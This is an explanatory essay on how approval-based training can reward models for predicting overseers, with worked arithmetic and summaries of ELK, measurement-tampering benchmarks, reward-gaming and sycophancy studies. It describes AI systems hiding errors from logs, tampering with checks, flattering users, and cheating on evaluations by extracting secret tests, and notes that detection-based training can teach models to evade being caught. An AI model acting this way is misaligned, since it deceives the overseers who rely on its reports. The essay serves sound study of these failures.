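When raters' own labels decide the score, a student that copies the raters' habits can beat one that ignores them, and training on those labels favors copying in the same way. The earlier example had 1,000 answers, 100 of them misleading, and two candidate rules, the quality rule and the cue rule. A third candidate, the overseer rule, gives each answer the label that the overseer would give it. If the overseer is consistent, this rule matches all 1,000 labels at every catch rate, while the quality rule matches 980 at a catch rate of 0.8 and 999 at 0.99. At a catch rate of 1, the quality rule also matches all 1,000, so the labels can't be used to distinguish it from the overseer rule. If the misleading answers are missing from the data, all three rules match the remaining 900 labels.

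A reward model is supposed to follow the overseer rule, since the pairwise loss trains it only to predict the overseer's choices. The rule is a problem in a system whose behavior should depend on quality, such as a policy or a student more capable than its teacher.

### A rule without exceptions

In Waterbirds, a developer can increase the training loss from relying on the background by giving the minority images more weight. Reweighting can't do this to the overseer rule, because no labels contradict it. Even if a developer knew which 100 answers were misleading and counted each one nine times, the rule would still fit every label, so its worst-group accuracy, measured against the overseer's labels, would be 100%.

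The analogy with spurious features fails here. A picture's background matches the species in some pictures and not in others, but the overseer's judgment always matches the label because it produces the label. The cue rule is the special case of the overseer rule in which the overseer judges only by tone.

More data of the same kind makes things worse for quality. Suppose a training method favours the quality rule, perhaps because it is simpler, and this preference is strong enough to offset 50 wrongly predicted labels. With *N* answers and a misleading share *m*, the quality rule gets *Nm*(1 − *c*) labels wrong and the overseer rule gets none. The method therefore chooses quality only while

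$$N\,m\,(1-c) < 50$$

| Catch rate | Number of answers at which the overseer rule catches up, if 10% are misleading |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 2,500 |
| 0.99 | 50,000 |
| 1 | never |

Real training doesn't trade simplicity against errors at a fixed rate, but any limited preference for quality will behave similarly. Extra data never helps quality against the overseer rule, though in the earlier comparison with the cue rule it helped whenever the catch rate was above one half.

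### The human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this problem using an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. The system has a predictor that forecasts what a security camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, and the system picks actions whose videos look good. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor would presumably need information about the tampering.

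The researchers want to extract that information by training a reporter, an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious training data are simple scenarios in which people can tell what happened. At least two reporters would do well on them. A direct translator turns the predictor's information into an answer, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. Both give the same answers in every training scenario, so they have the same loss. Their answers differ when the diamond is gone and no person could tell from the video.

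The human simulator and the direct translator tie only if the labels are perfect. If the labellers make a mistake, the simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues roughly estimate that if 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, the error rate needs to be well below 1 in 10,000. They suggest penalising only answers that a person is confident are wrong, and training a second AI system to point out how the person might be mistaken. These steps reduce the number of wrong labels but don't break the tie.

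Better labels don't reliably rule out a reporter that predicts what an overseer would believe. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people and then labels the outcomes. The operator knows about the tampering, so the labels are correct even where the evidence misleads other people. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer now makes errors. But a reporter that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could have thought of, fits the new labels too. It fails only when the AI system uses a trick that no person would understand. If AI assistants help the operator learn more, the reporter can imitate a person with that knowledge. Better labels therefore limit the failures to tricks that are harder to understand, which could help a lot in practice, but a reporter that predicts the overseer can still fit the data.

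Christiano and colleagues reject any training method for which they can describe one plausible failure. Their argument therefore shows that training could produce a human simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano estimated a chance of perhaps 50% that some method works even in the worst case.

### Overseers who see only part of what happened

An overseer can be careful and still mislabel an answer because something happened out of sight. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF with an overseer of this kind. The policy sees everything that happens, written *s*, while the overseer sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a log file. The overseer forms a belief *B* about what might have produced that observation and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF learns the value

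$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'} B\big(s'\mid O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

where *G* is the true value and the sum runs over everything that could have happened. This is the overseer rule written as a formula. It gives two events the same value if they look the same to the overseer.

In their example, an assistant installs software and the user reads the log. The assistant can redirect error messages away from the log, so an empty log may mean that an installation failed silently or that the assistant never tried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 10, a failure with visible errors −5, a failure with hidden errors −6 and an untouched system 0. Half of all attempts succeed, and the user thinks there is a 20% chance that an empty log is the result of a hidden failure.

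| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value as the user judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |

Hiding errors looks best, although showing them is better. With these numbers, the assistant would do better by showing errors only if the user suspected a hidden failure more than five times in six. Lang and colleagues simulated their own version of the example, and the policy switched behaviour exactly where they had calculated it would.

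Their main theorem covers cases in which what happened fully determines what the overseer observes, and the policy that looks best is not the best policy. In these cases, the best-looking policy must show at least one of two faults compared with the best policy. In deceptive inflation, the overseer overestimates the policy's results by more, which makes the policy look better. In overjustification, the policy gives up real value so that the overseer underestimates its results by less. An assistant that fills the log with unwanted detail to prove that it did the work would be overjustifying.

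The theorem follows because a policy's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate. The best-looking policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its overestimate must be higher or its underestimate lower. The theorem does not show how large either difference is, or how often the two policies differ. Lang and colleagues count the experiments by Wen and colleagues as evidence that deceptive inflation occurs in practice, though others dispute the interpretation of those experiments.

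A developer who knew exactly what the overseer believes could try to infer the true values from the overseer's choices. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes works, but that in other cases several value functions fit even unlimited feedback equally well. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant had arranged to hide errors. The feedback determines only an average value for the two cases, so it can't rule out a value function that strongly favours hiding errors. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the overseer's limited view found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguous feedback there.

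### Faked measurements

When a test suite or a sensor takes the overseer's place, a faked success is a misleading case. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets in which several measurements check for one outcome and something may have interfered with them. In the first, short Python programs may remove a "diamond" object from a list, and three checks test whether it is still there. A program can remove the diamond and also change a function so that a check still passes.

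Each dataset has a trusted part, where the examples are easy to understand and every measurement is correct, and an untrusted part, where some successes are fake. For the diamond programs, training used 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, and 10% of the untrusted ones were fake successes. A model that predicts whether all the checks pass would match all 25,000 labels, while a model that predicts whether the diamond is there would get about 2,000 wrong, even though the developers care about the diamond.

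Roger and colleagues compare their problem with spurious correlation and explain why the usual remedies don't carry over directly. The developer has only the measurement, even for examples where it disagrees with the truth. Giving those examples extra weight can't work, because nobody has identified any of them.

Researchers looked for other ways to separate real successes from fake ones. One method trains a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) to recognise cases where the checks disagree, since disagreement may come from a failed attempt at tampering. They hope the probe will also react to successful attempts.

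| Dataset | Result |
|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI system with a profit target | The disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect, and training a probe on trusted examples alone tended to rank fakes above real successes |
| Modified texts | The disagreement probe beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels |
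| Programs that pass their tests | No method beat the simple baselines |

In some places the paper describes the diamond results as nearly equal to those of a probe trained on the true labels, but in another it says they were not close. The datasets were fixed, so no model was trying to avoid detection. Even so, the first three datasets show that a model trained only to predict the measurements can retain some information about the truth. In the fourth, even a probe trained on the true labels did poorly, so the methods may have failed there mainly because the task was hard.

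### Do models learn such a rule?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic deliberately built a model that tried to please its reward model, and had four teams investigate it without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

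The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. According to these documents, for example, reward models rate recipes more highly if they include chocolate, even when it makes no sense. They then sampled several answers to each prompt and scored each by the number of biases it exploited. They used pairs of high- and low-scoring answers for DPO training. They held back five biases by removing every example in which a classifier found that one of the five applied.

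DPO made the model exploit the five held-out biases more often, as well as the ones in the training pairs. A general rule, "do what reward models like", combined with what the model had read about reward models, would explain this, whereas separate habits such as adding chocolate to recipes would not. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers, it exploited the held-out biases less than before. They suspect that the classifier missed some examples in which a held-out bias could have appeared but didn't, so the model learned not to use it.

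A harder test described a new bias in a news article and then asked about something else. The researchers checked whether the model followed the bias more often when the article attributed it to a reward model than to another source, such as an academic reviewer. The Llama model showed only a small difference, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. In the original Anthropic model, the difference had grown by 11 percentage points over training.

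This is evidence that a model can learn to aim at its rater's preferences in general, and apply that rule to preferences that training never rewarded. It is weak evidence that ordinary training produces such a model, because the documents told the model what reward models score highly, and the researchers generated many of the high-scoring answers by instructing the model to maximise the reward model's score. The scoring also ignored quality. Human raters do reward quality, and a model would have to infer their biases from their choices.

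Evidence from 2026 comes from less artificial training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, defines a reward-seeker as a model that targets the judgments of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, instead of the behaviour its designers intended. The paper notes that training checkpoints of several frontier models have reasoned explicitly, without special prompting, about what the grader would score highly. The accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), introduces the problem with the CoinRun agent and a pneumonia classifier that recognised hospitals instead of disease. The comparison fits in that all three models follow a proxy, but only the grader's judgment is certain to match the label.

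Researchers call reasoning about the test or the grader "metagaming". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) warn in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that it makes a model's behaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that by the end of one phase of reinforcement learning, this reasoning was so elaborate that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. OpenAI also describes how a model can guess wrong about the grader. A model may recognise an alignment test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards following every instruction.

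*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tested whether a trained policy could predict its scorer, a language model that simulated each plan's outcome. The test used 441 pairs of plans from the training record. Both plans in a pair were written for the same prompt, but only one had scored points. The policy couldn't reliably tell which one. Training can therefore raise a model's score without giving it an accurate picture of the scorer, or at least one it can use when asked. All the graders in the 2026 results were automated, so none of those results shows how well a model predicts human overseers.

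### Is predicting people harder than being right?

Christiano and colleagues argue that a penalty on complexity may not favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The penalty counts against the simulator because it needs a model of a person's reasoning, while the translator only has to find information the AI system already has. But the size of the human model is fixed, they argue, while translation becomes more complicated as the AI system's concepts move away from ours. For example, a predictor that represents a room as atoms would need a long translation to say how many people are in it.

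They consider a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse the predictor's work while the simulator has to reason from the video to a conclusion. They leave open whether a carefully designed dataset could make this advantage decisive.

A reporter could also save time by mixing the two approaches. Suppose a robber fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is fixed, the predictor can tell that a person will believe the diamond is safe, though it may not yet have worked out whether the theft happens. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as either the diamond is safe or a person will think so can therefore finish before an honest one. This is the earlier rule "call an answer good if it is good or looks good", but here a preference for speed leads to it instead of wrong labels.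 *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues did this work, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could earn that reward too, by choosing at random among the stories that fit the video.

When asked to predict how somebody else would answer a task, today's language models often seem to default to solving it themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), several models had to predict another model's verdicts on film reviews, in a sample where that model was right half the time. Their predictions matched its verdicts only 45–53% of the time, because they mostly gave the correct sentiment. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026), simulated students mostly didn't make the same errors as the real students they stood in for.

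Training can narrow this gap. *TRACER* (2026) showed annotators pairs of conversations, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. They were right more than 98% of the time when a general-purpose language model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, about chance, when the user was a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the role. Sounding like a person is easier than making a person's mistakes, so this result is only weak evidence that training can reproduce human judgments. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested decisions more directly. It trained five small networks on the internal features of an existing language model, using about 21,000 human decisions, to predict what people decide after reading an explanation. The paper reports that this predictor generalises well to new explanations. Learning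 to predict people's decisions may therefore require much less than modelling a whole person.

The overseer rule also has an advantage only if people's mistakes follow a pattern. Take the 1,000 answers at a catch rate of 0.8, so that the overseer mislabels 20:

| How the 20 mistakes arise | Labels that match the quality rule | Labels that match the best prediction of the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Every misleading answer has a 20% chance of fooling the overseer | about 980 | about 980 |
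| The overseer always misses errors that take more than five minutes to check | 980 | 1,000 |

In the first row, the best guess about the overseer's label for any answer is the answer's true quality, so the two rules are the same. A large model could memorise the 20 mistakes, but that wouldn't help it predict new labels. In the second row, a model can learn what fools the overseer.

Real raters are somewhere between these rows. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors often disagreed, so many individual choices are hard to predict, but they shared a large part of their preferences. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment missed nearly all the factual errors in authoritative answers, so a learner could predict most of the labels on those answers by assuming the rater will find nothing wrong.

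Theories of weak-to-strong training also link the student's success to teacher errors it can't copy. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes earlier work in which a strong model outperforms its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including training that stops before the student has learned the teacher's errors. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows that a simple kind of student picks up only part of its supervisor's error, so the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best one to learn from. A language model may not pick up a human overseer's occasional slips, but it can easily learn the overseer's liking for a particular style, as one did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with bold text.

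## How selection for approval makes rare cases common

A policy writes the answers that the reward model scores, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, including bad answers that look good. The earlier set of 1,000 answers contained 60 of these. After training, a set of the same size could contain 600, even if every overseer judged each answer exactly as before. A classifier has no comparable influence on its inputs. In Waterbirds, researchers decided before training how many waterbirds would appear on land, and a model that misjudges all of them doesn't make them more common.

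The analogy therefore fails on a second point, in addition to the labels. The share of misleading cases stays the same for a classifier, but for a policy it can change by an amount that depends on which answers score highest.

### Picking the best-looking answer

The simplest kind of selection is to have a model write *n* answers to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 0.1% of the model's answers are bad yet score above every good one. The winner is then bad whenever at least one of the *n* answers belongs to that 0.1%, which happens with probability

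$$1-0.999^{n}$$

Now suppose the model writes no such answers, and appearance and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.8. An answer that looks 1 standard deviation better than average is then, on average, 0.8 standard deviations better in quality. The best-looking of 1,000 answers looks about 3.24 standard deviations better than average, so its quality averages 2.59 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best-looking answer from a larger set keeps raising average quality, but the gap between appearance and quality also grows, from 0.31 standard deviations with 10 answers to 0.65 with 1,000.

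| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is a rare bad answer | Winner's average quality, bell curves only | Winner's average quality, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.23 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.01 | 1.62 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 2.59 | −0.31 |

The last column shows a case in which 99.9% of answers follow the bell curves and the other 0.1% are 2 standard deviations worse than average but outscore all the rest. As selection gets stronger, quality first rises and then falls below that of an answer picked at random. A developer who inspected 1,000 random answers beforehand would have a 37% chance of finding none of the bad ones.

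Reinforcement learning selects more gradually, but the arithmetic is similar. The best policy under a penalty for drift multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/β). If the rare bad answers score δ points above all the others, which score the same, the bad answers' share after training is

$$\frac{0.001\,e^{\delta/\beta}}{0.999+0.001\,e^{\delta/\beta}}$$

This share reaches one half when δ is 6.9 times β, and 99% when δ is 11.5 times β. A stronger penalty (a larger β) delays this increase but also slows any improvement in quality.

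### What decides whether quality rises or falls

An answer's error is the difference between how good it looks and how good it is. The effect of selecting for approval depends on how often this error is extreme and whether extreme errors tend to occur in bad answers.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes a worse guide once people optimise for it. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the size of this effect depends strongly on how likely very large errors in the measure are. When the errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between measure and goal falls to zero only very slowly as selection gets stricter. When extreme errors are more common than a bell curve allows, optimising the measure further can damage the goal, and it may become critical to stop optimising.

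*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that selection doesn't backfire when errors are rarely extreme and are independent of quality, but it also shows that this guarantee can fail when errors depend on quality. Suppose an overseer judges very good and very bad answers perfectly, but makes large errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within 1 standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling answers that the overseer overrated. The paper claims that the winner's quality falls back to average as selection gets stricter. A direct calculation puts the limit at 1 standard deviation above average, but quality stops rising either way. The paper suggests that such dependence may explain why an earlier study found that training against small reward models eventually lowered quality, even though reward models rarely seem to make extreme errors.

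*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) constructs a case with an even stronger dependence, in which scoring errors tend to be larger for worse answers and the highest-scoring answers are the worst ones.

The rare bad answers in the first example are unfavourable on both counts, because their errors are extreme and occur only on bad answers. The kind of error probably depends on the cue. Padding can appear in good or bad answers, so selecting for it mostly wastes the reader's time. Invented quotations are more closely tied to bad answers, since a policy with real evidence has less need to invent any. Ordinary test data are a poor guide to the errors a cue will produce under selection, because they contain few of the top-ranked answers that selection picks.

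### A reward function with 99.9% accuracy

Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues tested this with Sudoku in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (2022). A small network received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid and had to fill in the rest. The researchers trained a classifier to tell valid grids from invalid ones and used its estimate as the reward for reinforcement learning. A program can check any grid, so they also knew how many of the network's grids were actually valid.

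They ran three versions, which correspond closely to the wrong, scarce and missing labels described earlier.

| Flaw in the reward function's training data | Its accuracy on test data | Average reward during training | Valid grids written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% of the examples were invalid grids labeled valid, and all of them ended in 7 | 99.3% | rose above 0.8 | always under 15% |
| Labels were correct, but 99.9% of invalid grids repeated a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | about 0.96 | about 7% |
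| Labels were correct, but every grid ended in 1 | 96.5% | rose above 0.8 | under 10% |

In the first version, a network that imitated the examples labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, wrote valid grids 74.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the grids ended in 7. When the researchers tested the reward function on 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it had classified all of them as valid. This error had barely affected its overall accuracy while such grids were rare.

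In the second version, misleading cases became much more common even though every label was correct. In the reward function's training data, about 1 invalid grid in 1,000 had no repeated number in its last nine cells. Among the invalid grids that the network wrote in its first 1,500 training steps, about 9 in 10 had none, and they earned an average reward of 0.98 out of 1. The reward function was almost perfect on its training data but almost useless on the network's grids. Some of this shift may have existed before reinforcement learning began, since a network's mistakes need not resemble the invalid grids that researchers sample.

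Pang and colleagues saw the same pattern in machine translation, using a reward function trained on experts' marks for individual words. The experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of errors, probably correctly. During training, the share of translations containing an ellipsis rose above three quarters, and the system scored at most 21.0 on a standard measure of translation quality, compared with 23.1 before reinforcement learning. In another run, the model inserted the word "conduct" into sentences where it made no sense. That word made up 0.01% of the experts' data and was nearly always marked correct.

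The networks were small, and the researchers planted the Sudoku flaws deliberately. They also set the drift penalty in those experiments to whatever value gave the highest reward, which favours exploitation. The results show that high accuracy on test data offers little protection under selection, but not how often training goes wrong in this way. A person could also have spotted these problems by reading a few outputs, which is harder when the flaw is in the person's own judgment.

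### Human approval before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether training a model against an automatic score also makes it better at convincing people. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. Thirty-five experienced readers, who had the text in front of them, judged the first task, and 10 students who knew the programming language well judged the second. Evaluators had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, and could earn more for correct verdicts.

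For the questions, the training signal came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from a chatbot site. For programming, the researchers first observed that evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they used whether a program passed the two easiest tests as the training signal. This signal correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as well as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

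| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

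Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there comes from how the wrong answers were written. Evaluators didn't put less effort into checking the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes per question in both conditions, and spent slightly longer on its programs.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training made the model's invented evidence more convincing and its arguments more consistent. Before training, the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the arguments sometimes switched sides halfway. Wrong programs also became harder to read and avoided the errors that evaluators usually looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for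 the untrained model's program.

The last column also shows the share of wrong answers that evaluators caught. For questions, it fell from 59% to 35% with the task-specific reward model and from 53% to 30% with the general one, crossing the tie point of one half in both cases. For programs, it fell from 70% to 52%. These figures are not quite the rates at which evaluators catch misleading answers, because they include wrong answers that also look bad. Training may have moved more wrong answers into the group that looks good without changing the evaluators' judgment.

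To test their explanation, Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved increased much less. A flaw in the training signal therefore seems to have caused most of the effect. Others have asked whether that flaw was typical.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to extend the work and found problems in its code. After training, the question-answering model gave the same letter, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time. The code had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), to a few hundred tokens each. GPT-4o compared the shortened stories with the originals and rated 86–88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to answer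 the question.

The reward model had even less information. It was given the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story. The policy usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the policy could raise its score mainly by arguing better.

Chandna and colleagues reran the experiment with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and made the policy explain its reasoning before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they removed the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

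They did not repeat the human study, so they have no new figures on how often people approve wrong answers. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward model, but they expect it to have the same problem because it wasn't given the story either. For programming, they made only spot checks and found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but think the reported effects are probably much larger than standard training would produce.

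Wen and colleagues replied that popular training software commonly shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people have too little time to check every answer against a long article. They still call the effect unintended but concede that people could disagree about which effects count as unintended. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions neither that the stories were shortened nor that the reward model had no access to them.

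This dispute can be read as a disagreement about the catch rate, although neither side puts it that way. A reward model without the story must give two equally convincing arguments the same score, even if one defends the wrong answer. Its catch rate for such arguments is zero, so selection favours convincing arguments, whether right or wrong. With access to the story, the reward model can tell some of these arguments apart, and the policy can find more right answers. Both results fit this reading but leave open how much a typical overseer can check. The people in the original study had the story, so they could have judged better than the reward model, but they still approved most of the wrong answers after training. The reading remains an interpretation because neither team measured the reward model's catch rate, and the rerun changed several things at once.

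The rerun also doesn't show how convincing the wrong answers were, which still made up 28% of all answers. Suppose that training made them as persuasive as in the original experiment with the same reward model. Before training, 51% of answers would be wrong and people would approve 46.7% of those, or 24% of all answers. After training, 28% would be wrong and people would approve 70.2% of those, or 20% of all answers. People would approve fewer wrong answers overall, but their own checks would be less reliable.

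### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

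OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks user feedback probably contributed, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse.

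A small change in the weight given to user ratings can reverse the direction of selection, even if users' taste for flattery stays the same. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main signal and gains 2 points on user ratings. If the ratings have a weight of 0.4 relative to the main signal, flattery loses 0.2 points overall and becomes rarer with training. If the weight is 0.6, flattery gains 0.2 points and becomes more common.

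The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But if users reward flattery in training, their approval in a trial can't show that training has gone too far. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update because of positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

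This case comes from a deployed product and doesn't depend on the disputed experiments. However, the account is OpenAI's own and doesn't include figures for how much each change contributed. The users were also rating answers given to them, which Chandna and colleagues consider importantly different from paid annotators rating answers given to someone else.

### When cheating counts as success

A confident tone doesn't affect an automated scorer's result, but a policy can still find ways to pass the scorer's checks without doing the work. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the capabilities of frontier models, found this when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, meaning that it exploited bugs in the test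 environment or used strategies that the task disallowed. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating it detected | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
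| As success | over 270 hours | far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A scorer with no check for cheating would have given the highest figure. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of its competitors. Even the lowest figure depends on METR having caught most of the cheating.

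The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects the rate. The evaluation covers a finished model, so it doesn't show that training against flawed scorers caused the cheating. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

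METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was easy to see. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Selection can produce such a model without anyone intending it. If developers train against every instance of cheating they detect, they reduce the reward for obvious cheating but not for the cheating they miss. The rate of detected cheating then falls whether the model has become more honest or only harder to catch.

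METR could check these attempts against clear rules and known answers. Most jobs lack both, and an algorithm often can't score success in them, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. People have to judge the work instead, so it matters whether their judgment gets worse as tasks get harder.

### Do harder tasks make answers easier to misjudge?

The share of answers that are wrong but approved is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the overseer misses. If the overseer always misses 30% of errors, and a harder task raises the model's error rate from 10% to 40%, the share of wrong but approved answers rises from 3% to 12%. Harder tasks can therefore produce more of these answers even if the overseer remains just as good at spotting errors. It is less clear whether the overseer also gets worse at spotting errors on harder tasks.

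*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found signs that selection for approval makes plausible errors more common. The study compared families of models from OpenAI, Meta and the BigScience project, all dating from 2023 or earlier, on five kinds of question, from addition to science. It rated each question's difficulty by how often people would expect to fail it. Early models often avoided answering. Larger models with more training on instructions and human feedback avoided fewer questions but gave plausible wrong answers much more often, including errors on hard questions that human supervisors frequently overlooked. The study found no range of easy questions on which the models made no errors or people caught them all.

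More capable models may also make errors that are harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanation helps a rater judge whether its answer is correct. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, and the gap was concentrated on wrong answers. The researchers also followed two small open models through training, looking at wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters accepted when shown only the answer. With one of the models, Tulu 3.1, raters who also read the explanation caught 71.7% of these answers after supervised fine-tuning and 60.2% after DPO. The researchers suggest that training on preferences had made the explanations for wrong answers more fluent, removing signs of error.

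Those raters were language models. The researchers also tested 19 undergraduates on 40 competition problems, and the students agreed moderately well with the models. The students were 83.6% accurate when they saw only the answer and 80.9% accurate when they also saw the explanation, so explanations didn't help them. But the study didn't test whether preference training makes explanations more misleading to people.

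*Variation in Verification* (2025) gives reason to doubt that difficulty itself hides errors. It had language models check solutions to problems at four levels of difficulty. The models were worse at recognising correct answers to harder problems, but difficulty had no consistent effect on how well they spotted wrong ones. A model often solved the problem itself, got it wrong, and then rejected a correct solution that disagreed with its own. On this evidence, difficulty mostly adds to the other minority group, good answers that look bad. A human overseer who approves anything without a visible fault, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers mostly did, would instead accept bad answers that look good.

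Difficulty may also affect how often a policy tries to earn approval without doing the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle, all with deliberate loopholes, at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the models used the loopholes more often as the puzzles got harder. Each combination had only 10 runs.

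*SpecBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in long programming tasks. It measured the gap between a program's score on the tests the model could see and how well the program actually worked. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. No gap exceeded 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines, but some reached 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. More capable models had smaller gaps, which suggests that models cheat less when they can do the work.

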